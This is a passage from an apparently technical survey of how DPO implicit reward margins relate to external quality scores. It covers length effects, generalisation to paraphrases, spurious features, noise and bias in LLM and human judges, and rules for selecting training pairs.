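Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, extend this to many pairs. They use a linear approximation, in which a pair's margin changes in proportion to the change in the model's parameters, and assume that the model can fit every label. The direction of the parameter change then converges to the one that maximizes the smallest margin in the dataset for a change of a given length. Only some pairs, called support pairs, determine this direction, and they all end up with the same margin,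 the smallest in the dataset. A near tie and a clear win can therefore have equal margins if both are support pairs. Sasaki and Sato caution that the linear approximation may not hold throughout a large model's training.

They also trained GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters, on 100 pairs from Anthropic's dialogues and recorded the average log-probabilities.

| Passes over the data | Chosen response | Rejected response | Gap |
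|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The raw log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses grew by 116.9 after the first pass, although the labels stayed the same. Multiplying this growth by $\beta$ gives the change in the implicit margin. At $\beta=0.1$ the margin would have risen by 11.7, which multiplies the implied odds by about 120,000. Both responses became less likely, but the rejected one's probability fell much faster. The probability they lost must have gone to responses outside the dataset, whose quality the labels do not cover.

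Developers normally train for far fewer than a thousand passes, but the same process can begin much sooner in large models. Sasaki and Sato added up each pair's gradient weight as Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The 10% of pairs with the largest totals accounted for 12% of all the weight after one pass and 52% after three. By then, most pairs had margins large enough that they contributed little further gradient.

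Longer training should weaken agreement between the sizes of the margins and the score gaps most. It can also weaken agreement in their order, because pairs that are easy to fit end up with larger margins than harder pairs with larger score gaps. Sign agreement generally improves on the training pairs, but overfitting can reverse the margin's sign on new pairs, as it did in Chittepu and colleagues' second pass with ordinary DPO.

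Measuring the same held-out pairs at several checkpoints separates these effects. If training only stretches the margins, the factor that converts scores into implicit margins rises while sign agreement and rank correlation stay constant. If rank correlation falls, training is also changing the order of the pairs. The checkpoints should come from a single run with a fixed $\beta$, since changing $\beta$ affects both the scale of the margins and how training proceeds.

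The quality of generated text can also diverge from ranking accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' Pythia run, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training. Later, accuracy kept rising while win rate fell, even though the loss on test pairs was still improving. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing margins too far damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining.

### Length as a source of margin

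A response's implicit reward is a sum over its tokens. If $\delta_t$ is the change in the log-probability of token $t$ since the start of training, the implicit margin is

$$m=\beta\left(\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|}\delta_t^{\,w}-\sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|}\delta_t^{\,l}\right)$$

Length can affect this margin in two ways even when the responses are equally good. First, training may raise or lower the log-probabilities of tokens in general. Suppose tokens lose 0.05 on average, the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100. At $\beta=0.1$ the margin is then $0.1\times(-15+5)=-1$, so the rejected response has the higher implicit reward only because it is shorter. If tokens had gained 0.05 on average, the margin would be $+1$ and the longer response would have the higher implicit reward. The GPT-2 experiment shows that both responses in a pair can lose log-probability, though not necessarily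 at the same rate.

Second, random changes in the tokens' log-probabilities add up. If these changes are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, the standard deviation of the margin is $0.5\,\beta\sqrt{|y_w|+|y_l|}$. At $\beta=0.1$ this is 0.32 for two 20-token responses and 1.58 for two 500-token responses. In real text, changes to neighbouring tokens are probably correlated, which would make the spread grow faster with length. Pairs of long responses would therefore be over-represented among both the largest positive and the largest negative margins.

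Chen and colleagues show how much length matters when responses are ranked by likelihood. They note that chosen responses are usually longer, which lowers their total log-probability. The four models they compared ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs correctly by total log-probability, but 53% to 54% by average log-probability per token. They also found that the pairs whose order DPO has most difficulty correcting are substantially longer than the easy ones. This is expected because the gap between two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model is itself a sum over tokens.

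Subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities removes the baseline log-probability penalty for each extra token, so these figures overstate the problem for DPO's implicit reward. The changes $\delta_t$ remain, and neither result shows how much they contribute to a typical implicit margin.

A general rise or fall in token probabilities can reverse the sign of a margin when the two responses differ greatly in length but little in quality. Random variation mainly affects the order and size of margins, but it can also reverse small ones. An analyst can estimate the effect of the general shift by regressing the implicit margin on the external margin and the difference in length. In the example with a loss of 0.05 per token, the coefficient on length would be −0.005 for each extra token. The analyst can detect random variation by checking whether the spread around the fitted values grows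 with the combined length of the two responses. Comparing only responses of equal length removes the effect of the general shift but not the random variation.

Both tests assume that the score does not reward length. If it does, a policy that favours long responses will agree with the scorer more often because both favour length, not because the policy has learned to judge quality. Length-normalised training avoids the sum over tokens by changing the reward the model learns.

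### New responses and new wording

Training pairs cover a tiny part of what a model might write, so most implicit margins depend on generalisation. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models, which are trained separately. They trained both kinds from the same three language models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback, Anthropic's dialogues or conversations from Chatbot Arena. They tested each on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on pairs from five other datasets.

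On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit and implicit reward models were about even, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90%. The implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most. One exception was Gemma-2B trained on Chatbot Arena, where the implicit reward was about one point more accurate on UltraFeedback and averaged 60.1% on RewardBench, against 56.3% for the explicit model.

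The difference also affected further training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to label new responses for two more rounds of DPO, starting from a policy with a length-adjusted win rate of 10.1% on AlpacaEval. The win rate rose to 13.9% with the explicit reward model's labels and to 11.1% with the implicit reward's labels.

To find the cause, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained explicit and implicit reward models from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same pairs and the same Bradley-Terry loss. An explicit reward model computes its score from one hidden representation, the list of numbers that encodes the prompt and the whole response. An implicit reward model computes its reward from the probabilities of the individual tokens.

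This changes what a training step does to other responses. Razin and colleagues hold the hidden representations fixed and consider one step on a pair with representations $h^+$ and $h^-$. For an explicit reward model, the score of a new response with representation $\bar h$ changes by

$$\Delta r=\eta\,g\,\langle\bar h,\;h^+-h^-\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the pair's gradient weight. The score rises if the new response resembles the chosen one more than the rejected one, whatever words it uses. For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over every combination of a token in the new response with a token in a training response. Two responses of 200 tokens make 40,000 combinations. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two contexts by a coefficient. If the tokens are $a$ and $b$, and $p$ and $q$ are the next-token probabilities in the contexts of $a$ and $b$,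 the coefficient is

$$\rho=\mathbf 1[a=b]-q(a)-p(b)+\sum_v p(v)\,q(v)$$

Suppose that in both contexts the next word is "yes" or "sure", each with probability 0.5. If the chosen training response and the new response both use "yes", the coefficient is $1-0.5-0.5+0.5=0.5$, and the new response's reward rises. If the new response uses "sure", the coefficient is −0.5 and its reward falls. The two words mean much the same, but their probabilities sum to 1, so making one more likely makes the other less likely.

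Razin and colleagues showed this with prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit rewards to prefer agreement. Both reached 100% accuracy on the original responses. On paraphrases, the explicit rewards scored 100% and the implicit rewards about 2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit rewards had learned the opposite preference for the new words.

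The experiment with eight fixed responses is an extreme case. The larger experiments used ordinary preference data and also updated the hidden representations. One set of models was trained on UltraFeedback and the other on RewardMATH, which contains correct and incorrect mathematical solutions.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
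| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The mathematical results strongly support the explanation, provided that the RewardBench problems differ from the training data mainly in wording, as Razin and colleagues assume. The chat results are less clear, because rewording the responses narrowed the gap. The explicit models lost 8.7 points and the implicit rewards only 4.4. Razin and colleagues reply, in effect, that ordinary test responses are already new wordings of familiar content, which would explain why the implicit reward is 10.6 points behind before any paraphrasing. Lin and colleagues found a much smaller gap, at most 2.7 points, on UltraFeedback's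 own test pairs. They tuned the learning rate, number of passes and $\beta$ separately for the implicit reward, so training settings may explain part of the 10.6-point gap.

Razin and colleagues also tested three rival explanations. One is that the implicit reward has a harder task because the same model must both recognise good responses and be able to write them. They prove that a model can recognise good responses without being able to write them. It can separate every correct response from every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. For $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 22,000, so a model that started with a one-in-a-trillion chance of a correct answer would still almost never produce one.

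An experiment tested the proof on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to verify but hard to find. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, a 1-billion-parameter model's implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model, but the same 1-billion-parameter model generated no valid routes.

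The other two explanations are that an implicit reward uses the hidden representations of unfinished responses, which might be misleading, and that it subtracts a reference. Razin and colleagues tested these by training explicit reward models on the representations at every token and implicit reward models without a reference. Neither change accounted for the gap. The result without a reference is further evidence that errors in the reference are not the main reason for low accuracy.

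Sensitivity to wording can give margins the wrong sign, order and size on new responses. The two Llama models in *Less is More* may have shared a bias, and this sensitivity is one possible candidate. But after training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward was about 10 points more accurate than the explicit reward models on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not settle why.

Paraphrasing both responses in each pair and scoring them again directly tests whether wording causes the disagreement. If the implicit margins change but the external ones hardly do, the wording is responsible. An explicit reward model trained from the same starting model on the same pairs is a useful control, because the two rewards then have the same labels and differ only in how they turn the model's output into a score.

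### Features that accompany quality

A policy can also learn to favor a feature that the chosen responses share but that is not a reason to prefer them. Suppose that in every training pair the chosen response is one unit better in quality and has one unit more formatting. The labels cannot separate the two features, and gradient descent starting from zero gives them equal weight. If the implicit margin on these pairs reaches 2, each feature contributes 1. On a new pair where the responses are equal in quality but one has one unit more formatting, the margin is 1 when it should be 0. If one response is one unit better but has two units less formatting, its margin is $1-2=-1$, which has the wrong sign.

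Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, analyse this for a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features, apart from a term for the prompt. They divide the features into core ones, which determine the preference, and spurious ones, which only correlate with it. The implicit margin then has two parts:

$$m=\beta\big(\tilde\theta_c^{\top}\Delta\phi_c+\tilde\theta_s^{\top}\Delta\phi_s\big)$$

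Here $\Delta\phi_c$ and $\Delta\phi_s$ are the differences in core and spurious features between the two responses, and $\tilde\theta_c$ and $\tilde\theta_s$ are the changes in the policy's weights since the start of training. Spurious weights can grow because chosen responses have more of a spurious feature on average, or because differences in that feature correlate with differences in quality. More pairs from the same source do not help, since they have the same patterns.

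Within the training distribution, the spurious feature's effect on the margin's sign may be hard to see, because the feature helps to predict the label. The order and size of the margins depart from the score first, because the margin rises with the amount of the feature as well as with quality. Signs reverse when the correlation between the feature and the label weakens or changes direction.

Moya and colleagues isolate the spurious part of the margin using ties, which are pairs with equal core features and different spurious ones. The first term of the margin is zero for a tie, so the rest is spurious. They summarise the spurious part as the mean squared implicit margin over a set of ties.

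The same ties can reduce the problem. Moya and colleagues add them to the training data with a randomly chosen winner. Averaged over both possible winners, the gradient of the loss with respect to the spurious weights is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac m2\right)\Delta\phi_s$$

A tie has no effect if the policy's implicit margin $m$ on it is already zero. If the spurious differences follow a normal distribution with the same correlations as in the training data, the expected reduction in spurious reliance is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, so a tie with a margin of 4 reduces it about eight times as much as one with a margin of 1. This formula holds for small additions to the training data, but in simulations with linear policies, ranking ties by absolute margin remained useful for larger additions. About 100 ties with the largest absolute margins restored as much accuracy as 300 random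 ones.

They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model recommends one of two hotels. Quality depends on price, distance, star rating and a fixed random term, while seven other details, such as the age of the building, correlate positively with quality in training but negatively in the test. In the second, the safe response is always better, but it usually has more emojis in training and fewer in the test. The table shows test accuracy after adding 500 ties.

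| Task | Random ties | Ties with the largest absolute implicit margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

Training on the ties with the largest margins helped most, so those margins reflected a reliance on misleading features. It is less certain how much of the disagreement in ordinary preference data has this cause. Moya and colleagues could construct exact ties because they controlled the spurious features. In natural text, removing a list or shortening an explanation may also change the quality of the response, and the resulting margin would then not be purely spurious. The translation ties described earlier are a weaker test for the same reason.

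Verbosity is a common spurious feature, so a learned preference for length can look like the effect of summing log-probability changes over tokens. Training on pairs in which the chosen response is longer exactly half the time, at every level of quality, helps separate the two because it removes the correlation that the policy could learn while still computing the margin as a sum over tokens.

Edits such as removing emojis also change the wording, which makes spurious features hard to distinguish from the token-level sensitivity that Razin and colleagues describe. An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs can also help tell them apart. If it too scores the edited and unedited responses differently, both models probably learned to use the feature from the training data. If only the implicit margin changes, sensitivity to particular tokens is the more likely cause.

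## Why the quality score can mislead

When a policy's implicit margin disagrees with a score gap, the score may be wrong. It can be noisy, meaning the same judge would give a different number on a second attempt. It can also be consistently wrong, for instance because the judge avoids the ends of its scale. Noise pulls a correlation towards zero, but consistent errors can lower or raise it.

### How noise lowers a correlation

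Suppose the external margin is the true difference in quality plus a random error that is unrelated to both the true difference and the implicit margin. The error does not change the covariance between the two margins on average, but it widens the spread of the external one. A correlation is the covariance divided by both spreads, so it falls. The reliability $R$ of a measurement is the share of its variance that is not noise. With $R_d$ for the external margin and $R_m$ for the implicit margin, the attenuation formula, which goes back to Charles Spearman in 1904, is

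$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_d\,R_m}$$

For a single trained model, $R_m$ is close to 1, because computing the log-probabilities again gives almost the same values.

The gap between two scores is often much less reliable than either score. Suppose each score has a variance of 1, with 0.7 from quality and 0.3 from noise, and the two scores on a prompt correlate at 0.5 because easy prompts tend to get good answers. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the shared part, leaving a variance of $2(0.7-0.5)=0.4$ from quality. The noise doesn't cancel and contributes $2\times0.3=0.6$. The gap's total variance is therefore 1, and its reliability is only 0.4, compared with 0.7 for each score.

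A policy whose implicit margins exactly matched the true quality differences would correlate with these external margins at only $\sqrt{0.4}=0.63$. If both margins are normally distributed around zero, their signs would agree on 72% of pairs. The correlation drops further when the noisy scores also decide which response counts as chosen, because every external margin is then positive, which narrows the range, and some pairs have the worse response marked as chosen. Under the same assumptions, the perfect policy's correlation falls to 0.44.

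Noise of this kind probably does not fully explain the 0.3 that Chittepu and colleagues measured after ordinary DPO. If the gaps had a reliability of about 0.21, a perfect policy would also show 0.3, but its margins would agree in sign with the scores on only 65% of pairs. The study found 71%. This check is rough because it assumes normally distributed margins, and real margins are not exactly normal.

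An analyst who knows the reliability can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability. This estimate is sensitive to errors in the reliability. An observed correlation of 0.32 becomes 0.41 if the reliability is 0.6 and 0.72 if it is 0.2. *Measured or Real?* (2026) recommends correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and using their upper confidence bounds in the division to keep the correction small.

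Some statistics called reliabilities don't belong in the formula for correcting a correlation for noise. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) computed KR-20, a standard coefficient of internal consistency, for the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5 and obtained 0.5223. Verdicts with no scoring errors gave 0.5231. The coefficient mostly reflected the set of responses, so using it to correct a correlation would have inflated a figure that noise had not lowered.

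Repeating the same judgment is a more direct test. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts went against its own majority verdict. Each judge gave the same verdict every time on at least eight pairs but changed its verdict more than 20% of the time on eight others. The responses were deliberately close in quality, so ordinary pairs should give steadier verdicts.

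Averaging repeated scores reduces this noise. With $k$ independent runs, reliability rises from $R$ to $kR/(1+(k-1)R)$, so four runs would raise a reliability of 0.4 to 0.73 and the perfect policy's correlation from 0.63 to 0.85. Averaging scores from different judges also removes some errors that one judge would repeat, but not the errors that judges share. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a mean correlation of 0.219 between the errors of ten judges on UltraFeedback, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.4 independent judges.

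Human ratings can be even noisier. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) used 45,796 ratings of AI responses to workplace tasks from people who reported experience in the relevant occupation. The estimated reliability of the occupations' average ratings was 0.093, so even a perfect judge's scores would correlate with those averages at only about 0.30.

### Judges that avoid the ends of the scale

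*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compares scores from three judge models with human scores on 5,717 answers to questions about images. The table gives the average judge score for each human score from 1 to 5, calculated from the average errors reported in the paper.

| Human score | LLaVA-Critic-7B | Phi-4, 15B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.73 | 2.98 | 1.89 |
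| 2 | 3.21 | 3.13 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.23 |
| 4 | 4.10 | 3.65 | 3.85 |
| 5 | 4.26 | 3.96 | 4.13 |

On average, all three judges rank the five groups correctly. But the four-point gap between the worst and best answers shrinks to 1.5 points for LLaVA-Critic, 1.0 for Phi-4 and 2.2 for Gemini.

The steps between human scores shrink unevenly, which can reverse the order of two gaps. For LLaVA-Critic, the one-point human gap between 2 and 3 becomes 0.58, while the two-point gap between 3 and 5 becomes 0.47. A policy with the right margins would then seem to have ranked these two preferences in the wrong order. If every step shrank by the same factor, no correlation would change.

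Part of the compression may come from the human scores. Only one annotator scored each answer, and some answers marked 1 presumably deserved more, so even a perfect judge would score this group above 1 on average. LLaVA-Critic's correlation with human scores was 0.402 on the first set and 0.906 on Polaris, a set of image captions with scores averaged over several annotators. Cleaner labels may explain some of the gap, but Polaris is also a single, better-defined task. Phi-4's correlation on Polaris was only 0.128, despite the cleaner labels.

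Text judges also use their scales very differently from people. Lyu and Thompson tested 33 judge configurations on a nine-point scale where 7 or more means acceptable. In 25 of them, the judge put at least 60% of pairs in the same order as the workers did, counting ties as half. But the share of responses the judges rated acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers.

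A judge's overall strictness affects margins less than acceptance rates, because a judge that scores every response two points too low still gets the differences between them right. Scores that barely vary are a bigger problem for margins. Llama-3.3-70B gave nearly constant scores and rated the two responses differently in only 5.1% of the pairs that workers had ranked, so almost all of its external margins were zero.

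### Equal gaps on different prompts

Pooling margins from many prompts assumes that a gap of 2 represents the same difference in quality on every prompt. Lyu and Thompson show why correct rankings do not guarantee this. Multiplying a judge's scores on each prompt by a positive factor and adding a constant preserves the rankings within that prompt, even if the factor and constant differ between prompts. Subtracting two scores on the same prompt cancels the constant, but the margin is still multiplied by that prompt's factor.

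Suppose a judge scores two answers to an arithmetic problem 8 and 6, and gives two poems the same scores. If 95% of people prefer the higher-scored answer and 60% prefer the higher-scored poem, the log-odds are 2.94 and 0.41. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a policy with those implicit margins would match these preferences exactly, even though the external margin is 2 for both pairs.

Reward models avoid part of this problem because their reward gaps estimate the log-odds of preference on every prompt. But log-odds measure how consistently people choose one response over another, not how much better it is. Nearly everyone may prefer the version of a letter without a spelling mistake, while people disagree about two very different holiday plans. Some training losses therefore let the noise level vary by prompt.

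The judges that Kumar and colleagues tested were much less precise on some kinds of prompt than on others. They used part of the human scores to calibrate an interval around each judge score that should contain the human score 90% of the time. For LLaVA-Critic, the average interval was 2.08 points wide on questions about image aesthetics and 3.50 on infographics, where a width of 4 would cover the whole scale. Its scores correlated with human scores more strongly on charts (0.507) than on any of the other 13 categories, but the average interval for charts was still 3.08 points wide. A one-point gap between its scores for two answers about a chart is therefore weak evidence of a one-point difference in quality, although it ranks such answers comparatively well.

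### Scoring format and position

The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the margin. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score the same 15,406 UltraFeedback responses in five formats. In three of the formats, the judge grades one response at a time. In the anchored format, it compares each response with a fixed, fairly good response to the same prompt, and in the tournament format, it compares every pair of responses to a prompt once. The table shows the results for one judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

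| Format | Two random responses tie | Top score on a prompt is tied | Selects a response that GPT-4 scored highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50% | 78% | 50.5% |
| 1 to 5 | 24% | 60% | 58.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 14% | 45% | 60.7% |
| Anchored comparison | 37% | 23% | 52.6% |
| Tournament | 7% | 5% | 54.4% |

Random selection would score 35.7% in the last column. Accept-or-reject verdicts allow external margins of only −1, 0 or 1, so they cannot rank two preferences with the same margin by strength. Kendall's tau-b corrects for ties, which hides this loss of information and makes accept-or-reject, the coarsest format, look best for two of the three judges.

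A 0-to-100 scale is also coarser than it looks. The judges used between 33 and 37 of the 101 possible scores, mostly multiples of five. Their scores tied as often as they would on a scale with 7 to 10 values used equally often. A gap of 5 points may therefore be the smallest difference a judge normally gives.

Comparing responses in pairs introduces a bias toward one position. Gondara and colleagues had each judge compare 500 responses with the anchor in both orders, on a scale from −2 to 2, with positive values favouring the response shown first. If $q$ is the judge's preference for the response and $b$ is its bias toward the first position, the verdict is $q+b$ when the response comes first and $-q+b$ when it comes second, so half their sum is $b$ and half their difference is $q$.

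The average position bias was −0.33 for both DeepSeek and Qwen3.5-9B, toward the second response, and +0.89 for Nemotron-30B, toward the first. Suppose that Nemotron prefers a response by 0.5 apart from this bias. Its verdict favours that response by 1.39 when it is listed first, but favours the other response by 0.39 when the order is reversed. Researchers who use only one order could therefore blame the policy for a disagreement that the order caused. In the tournament, which never swapped positions, Nemotron selected the first of four responses 67.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected without bias.

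These differences had no clear effect on training. Gondara and colleagues fine-tuned models on the responses that DeepSeek selected in each format, and no format reliably beat another. The experiment could have missed differences in win rate of less than about 3 to 5 percentage points. It also used supervised fine-tuning on the best responses, which doesn't depend on the size of the gap between scores.

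### Grading against a rubric and comparing directly

Careful human graders can also produce poor scores. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers to evaluate AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks, such as summarising a court order or revising a clause. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, instructed to make each one excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as precision and depth of analysis. On each task, a lawyer either graded three answers against a rubric that legal experts had written for that task, or compared the same kinds of answer in pairs. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 comparisons.

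| | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgements that favour the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The difference is much larger in the first row because pooling many lawyers' judgements on a task averages out their individual errors. A single comparison was still wrong a third of the time. The rubrics did poorly partly because they gave answers of different quality the same number of points in about three quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons.

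The result depends on the intended order being the true one. Better answers were also usually longer, and the lawyers may have favoured length. When returning lawyers judged 300 pairs in which the longer answer was the worse one, the results implied that about 66% of the original advantage over guessing was associated with length. Length may be part of quality in legal work, so favouring it is not necessarily a bias. The rubrics might also have been unusually ill-suited to these differences.

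Gondara and colleagues, by contrast, found that comparisons agreed less with GPT-4's scores than ratings on a five-point or hundred-point scale did. But their standard was a set of rubric scores, and their comparisons suffered from position bias, so the two studies do not contradict each other. If the lawyers' result holds more widely, a policy trained on people's comparisons could be right on many pairs where it disagrees with a rubric score.

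### Labels that contradict a reward model

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked the labels of five public preference datasets with FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), the reward model gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Agreement was higher in the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors make the worse response easier to recognise.

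A policy that had learned such a dataset's labels perfectly could therefore agree in sign with this reward model on at most 70% to 80% of pairs. An imperfect policy would normally agree on fewer. If the policy matches 71% of the labels, the reward model matches 75%, and their errors are independent, they agree on $0.71\times0.75+0.29\times0.25=0.605$, or about 60% of pairs. In practice, both probably make errors on some of the same difficult pairs, which would raise their agreement.

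When the quality score contradicts the preference label, the contradiction doesn't show which is wrong. Djuhera and colleagues attribute the contradictions mainly to faulty labels, and suggest that some choices were arbitrary because the two responses were almost identical. HelpSteer's reward gaps cluster around zero, which supports that suggestion. A second reward model led to similar conclusions, but reward models can share errors. The pair with margins of 6.2 and −5.5 shows that a reward model can be badly wrong even when the gap is large.

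Djuhera and colleagues also built a new dataset, UltraMix, from pairs on which the label and the reward model agreed. It is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, and the Llama-3.1-8B model they trained on it averaged 56.0% over 14 benchmarks, compared with 54.0% for TuluDPO. They filtered by prompt quality, task type and the chosen response's reward too, and found that no single filter was enough. The gain therefore does not establish that the contradicted labels were wrong.

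### When the policy produces its own labels

All the errors so far concern scores from outside the policy. DICE, a bootstrapping method from Chen and colleagues, instead uses the policy's own implicit reward to select the chosen and rejected responses for another round of DPO from 16 generated for each prompt. Without correction, the chosen response was on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected one, so Chen and colleagues subtract a per-character penalty from the reward, set to bring the average difference close to zero. In their best-performing version, half of each training set consists of the original preference pairs, to limit the damage from mistaken labels.

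If an analyst used this reward as the quality score, the external and implicit margins would be equal before the new round, apart from the length penalty. They would agree just as closely even if the policy always preferred the worse response. During the round, DPO pushes the new implicit margins to match the signs of the labels, so high agreement on the training pairs afterwards shows only that the training worked.

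Scores from an outside judge are better evidence. After two rounds, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which GPT-4 Turbo judges, rose from 12.7% to 20.7% for a Zephyr model and from 18.2% to 27.6% for a Llama-3 model. The improvement did not continue beyond three rounds. Chen and colleagues warn that a model trained only on its own labels may keep reinforcing its current "belief".

The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's preferences on 69.8% of 500 pairs, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 preferences. Each figure has a sampling error of about four points. The pairs also came from the DICE dataset, so they were the ones that had the largest differences in implicit reward after the length correction. This probably favoured the implicit reward over the other two models.

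The evaluation can also be partly circular. In the experiments of Chittepu and colleagues, GPT-4's scores determined the training labels and also served as the standard on the test pairs. Testing on new pairs prevents a policy from scoring well by memorising labels, but the policy still gets credit for any bias it has learned from GPT-4, such as a bias toward long answers. These learned biases can raise the measured agreement, while noise lowers it.

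Even a scorer that was not used to produce the labels may make the same mistakes as the policy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used the most accurate models from particular providers or architectures to judge other models' answers. The judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. Human judgements or answers that a program can verify are a safer standard, unless they also supplied the training labels.

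## Choosing training pairs by the two margins

Preference datasets often contain more pairs than a model needs, including some that are mislabelled or nearly tied. Developers can score every pair before training and keep only the most useful ones. They can use either the external quality margin or the implicit reward margin as the score, but the two agree so weakly that each yields a largely different set of pairs.

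Let $d$ be a pair's external margin and $m$ its implicit margin. One rule keeps the pairs with the largest $d$, and another keeps those with the smallest $m$. *Less is More* proposes BeeS (Bayesian Aggregation for Preference data Selection), which favours pairs on which both margins are large. Huang and colleagues start from $d-m$, the amount by which the policy's margin falls short of the reward model's, and arrive at $|d|-|m|$, which they call alignment potential. The table shows which kinds of pair each rule keeps.

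| External margin | Implicit margin | Largest $d$ | Smallest $m$ | BeeS | Largest $d-m$ | Largest $\lvert d\rvert-\lvert m\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Large | Near zero | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Large | Strongly negative | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, first | No |
| Near zero | Large | No | No | Sometimes | No | No |
| Near zero | Near zero | No | Sometimes | No | No | No |
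| Near zero | Strongly negative | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The rules differ most on pairs where the external score is much higher for the chosen response but the policy's implicit reward is much higher for the rejected one. Such a pair is useful for training if the policy is wrong and harmful if the label is wrong, and the margins alone can't distinguish the two cases.

### Large external margins

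The argument for keeping pairs with large external margins is based on noise in the labels. Suppose the true reward gap between two responses is 2, and annotators misjudge it by +2 or −2, each half the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better response then wins with probability $\sigma(4)=0.98$ or $\sigma(0)=0.5$, which averages 0.74. A reward fitted to these labels has a gap of 1.05 instead of 2. *Less is More* calls this effect parameter shrinkage and derives it for rewards that are linear in fixed features, when the errors are small compared with the gap.

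Selecting pairs with large measured gaps counteracts the shrinkage in two ways. An error is less likely to reverse a large gap, so fewer of the selected labels are wrong. The selected gaps also tend to contain errors that enlarged them, which inflates the fitted reward. The reduction in wrong labels probably matters more, because multiplying every reward by the same factor does not change which response scores higher.

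This rule takes little compute, since it needs one pass of a reward model over the data and no trained policy. But it depends entirely on one scorer, and it keeps pairs that the policy may already rank correctly.

### Small implicit margins

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) select pairs by implicit margin, using no external scores beyond the labels. They compute each margin with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that has already been through iterative DPO, and use its supervised fine-tuned version as the reference. They then keep the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins and train a different model on them.

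They justify the rule with the DPO gradient, whose weight on a pair shrinks as the implicit margin grows. Among pairs with $m\ge 0$, both this weight and the uncertainty of the implied preference are highest at $m=0$, so they consider these pairs the most informative.

The algorithm departs slightly from this argument because it ranks pairs by signed margin, which puts negative margins before those near zero. Qi and colleagues describe negative margins as undesirable because they reverse the labelled preference, but the method doesn't exclude them. If the selector agrees with the labels on 90% of pairs or fewer, it scores the rejected response higher on every pair in the lowest 10%. Implicit rewards rarely exceed that accuracy on pairs outside their training data.

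The gradient argument also concerns the policy being trained, but the margins used to choose pairs come from the selector. The trained policy's margins all start at zero, so every pair has the same weight at first, whatever its margin under the selector.

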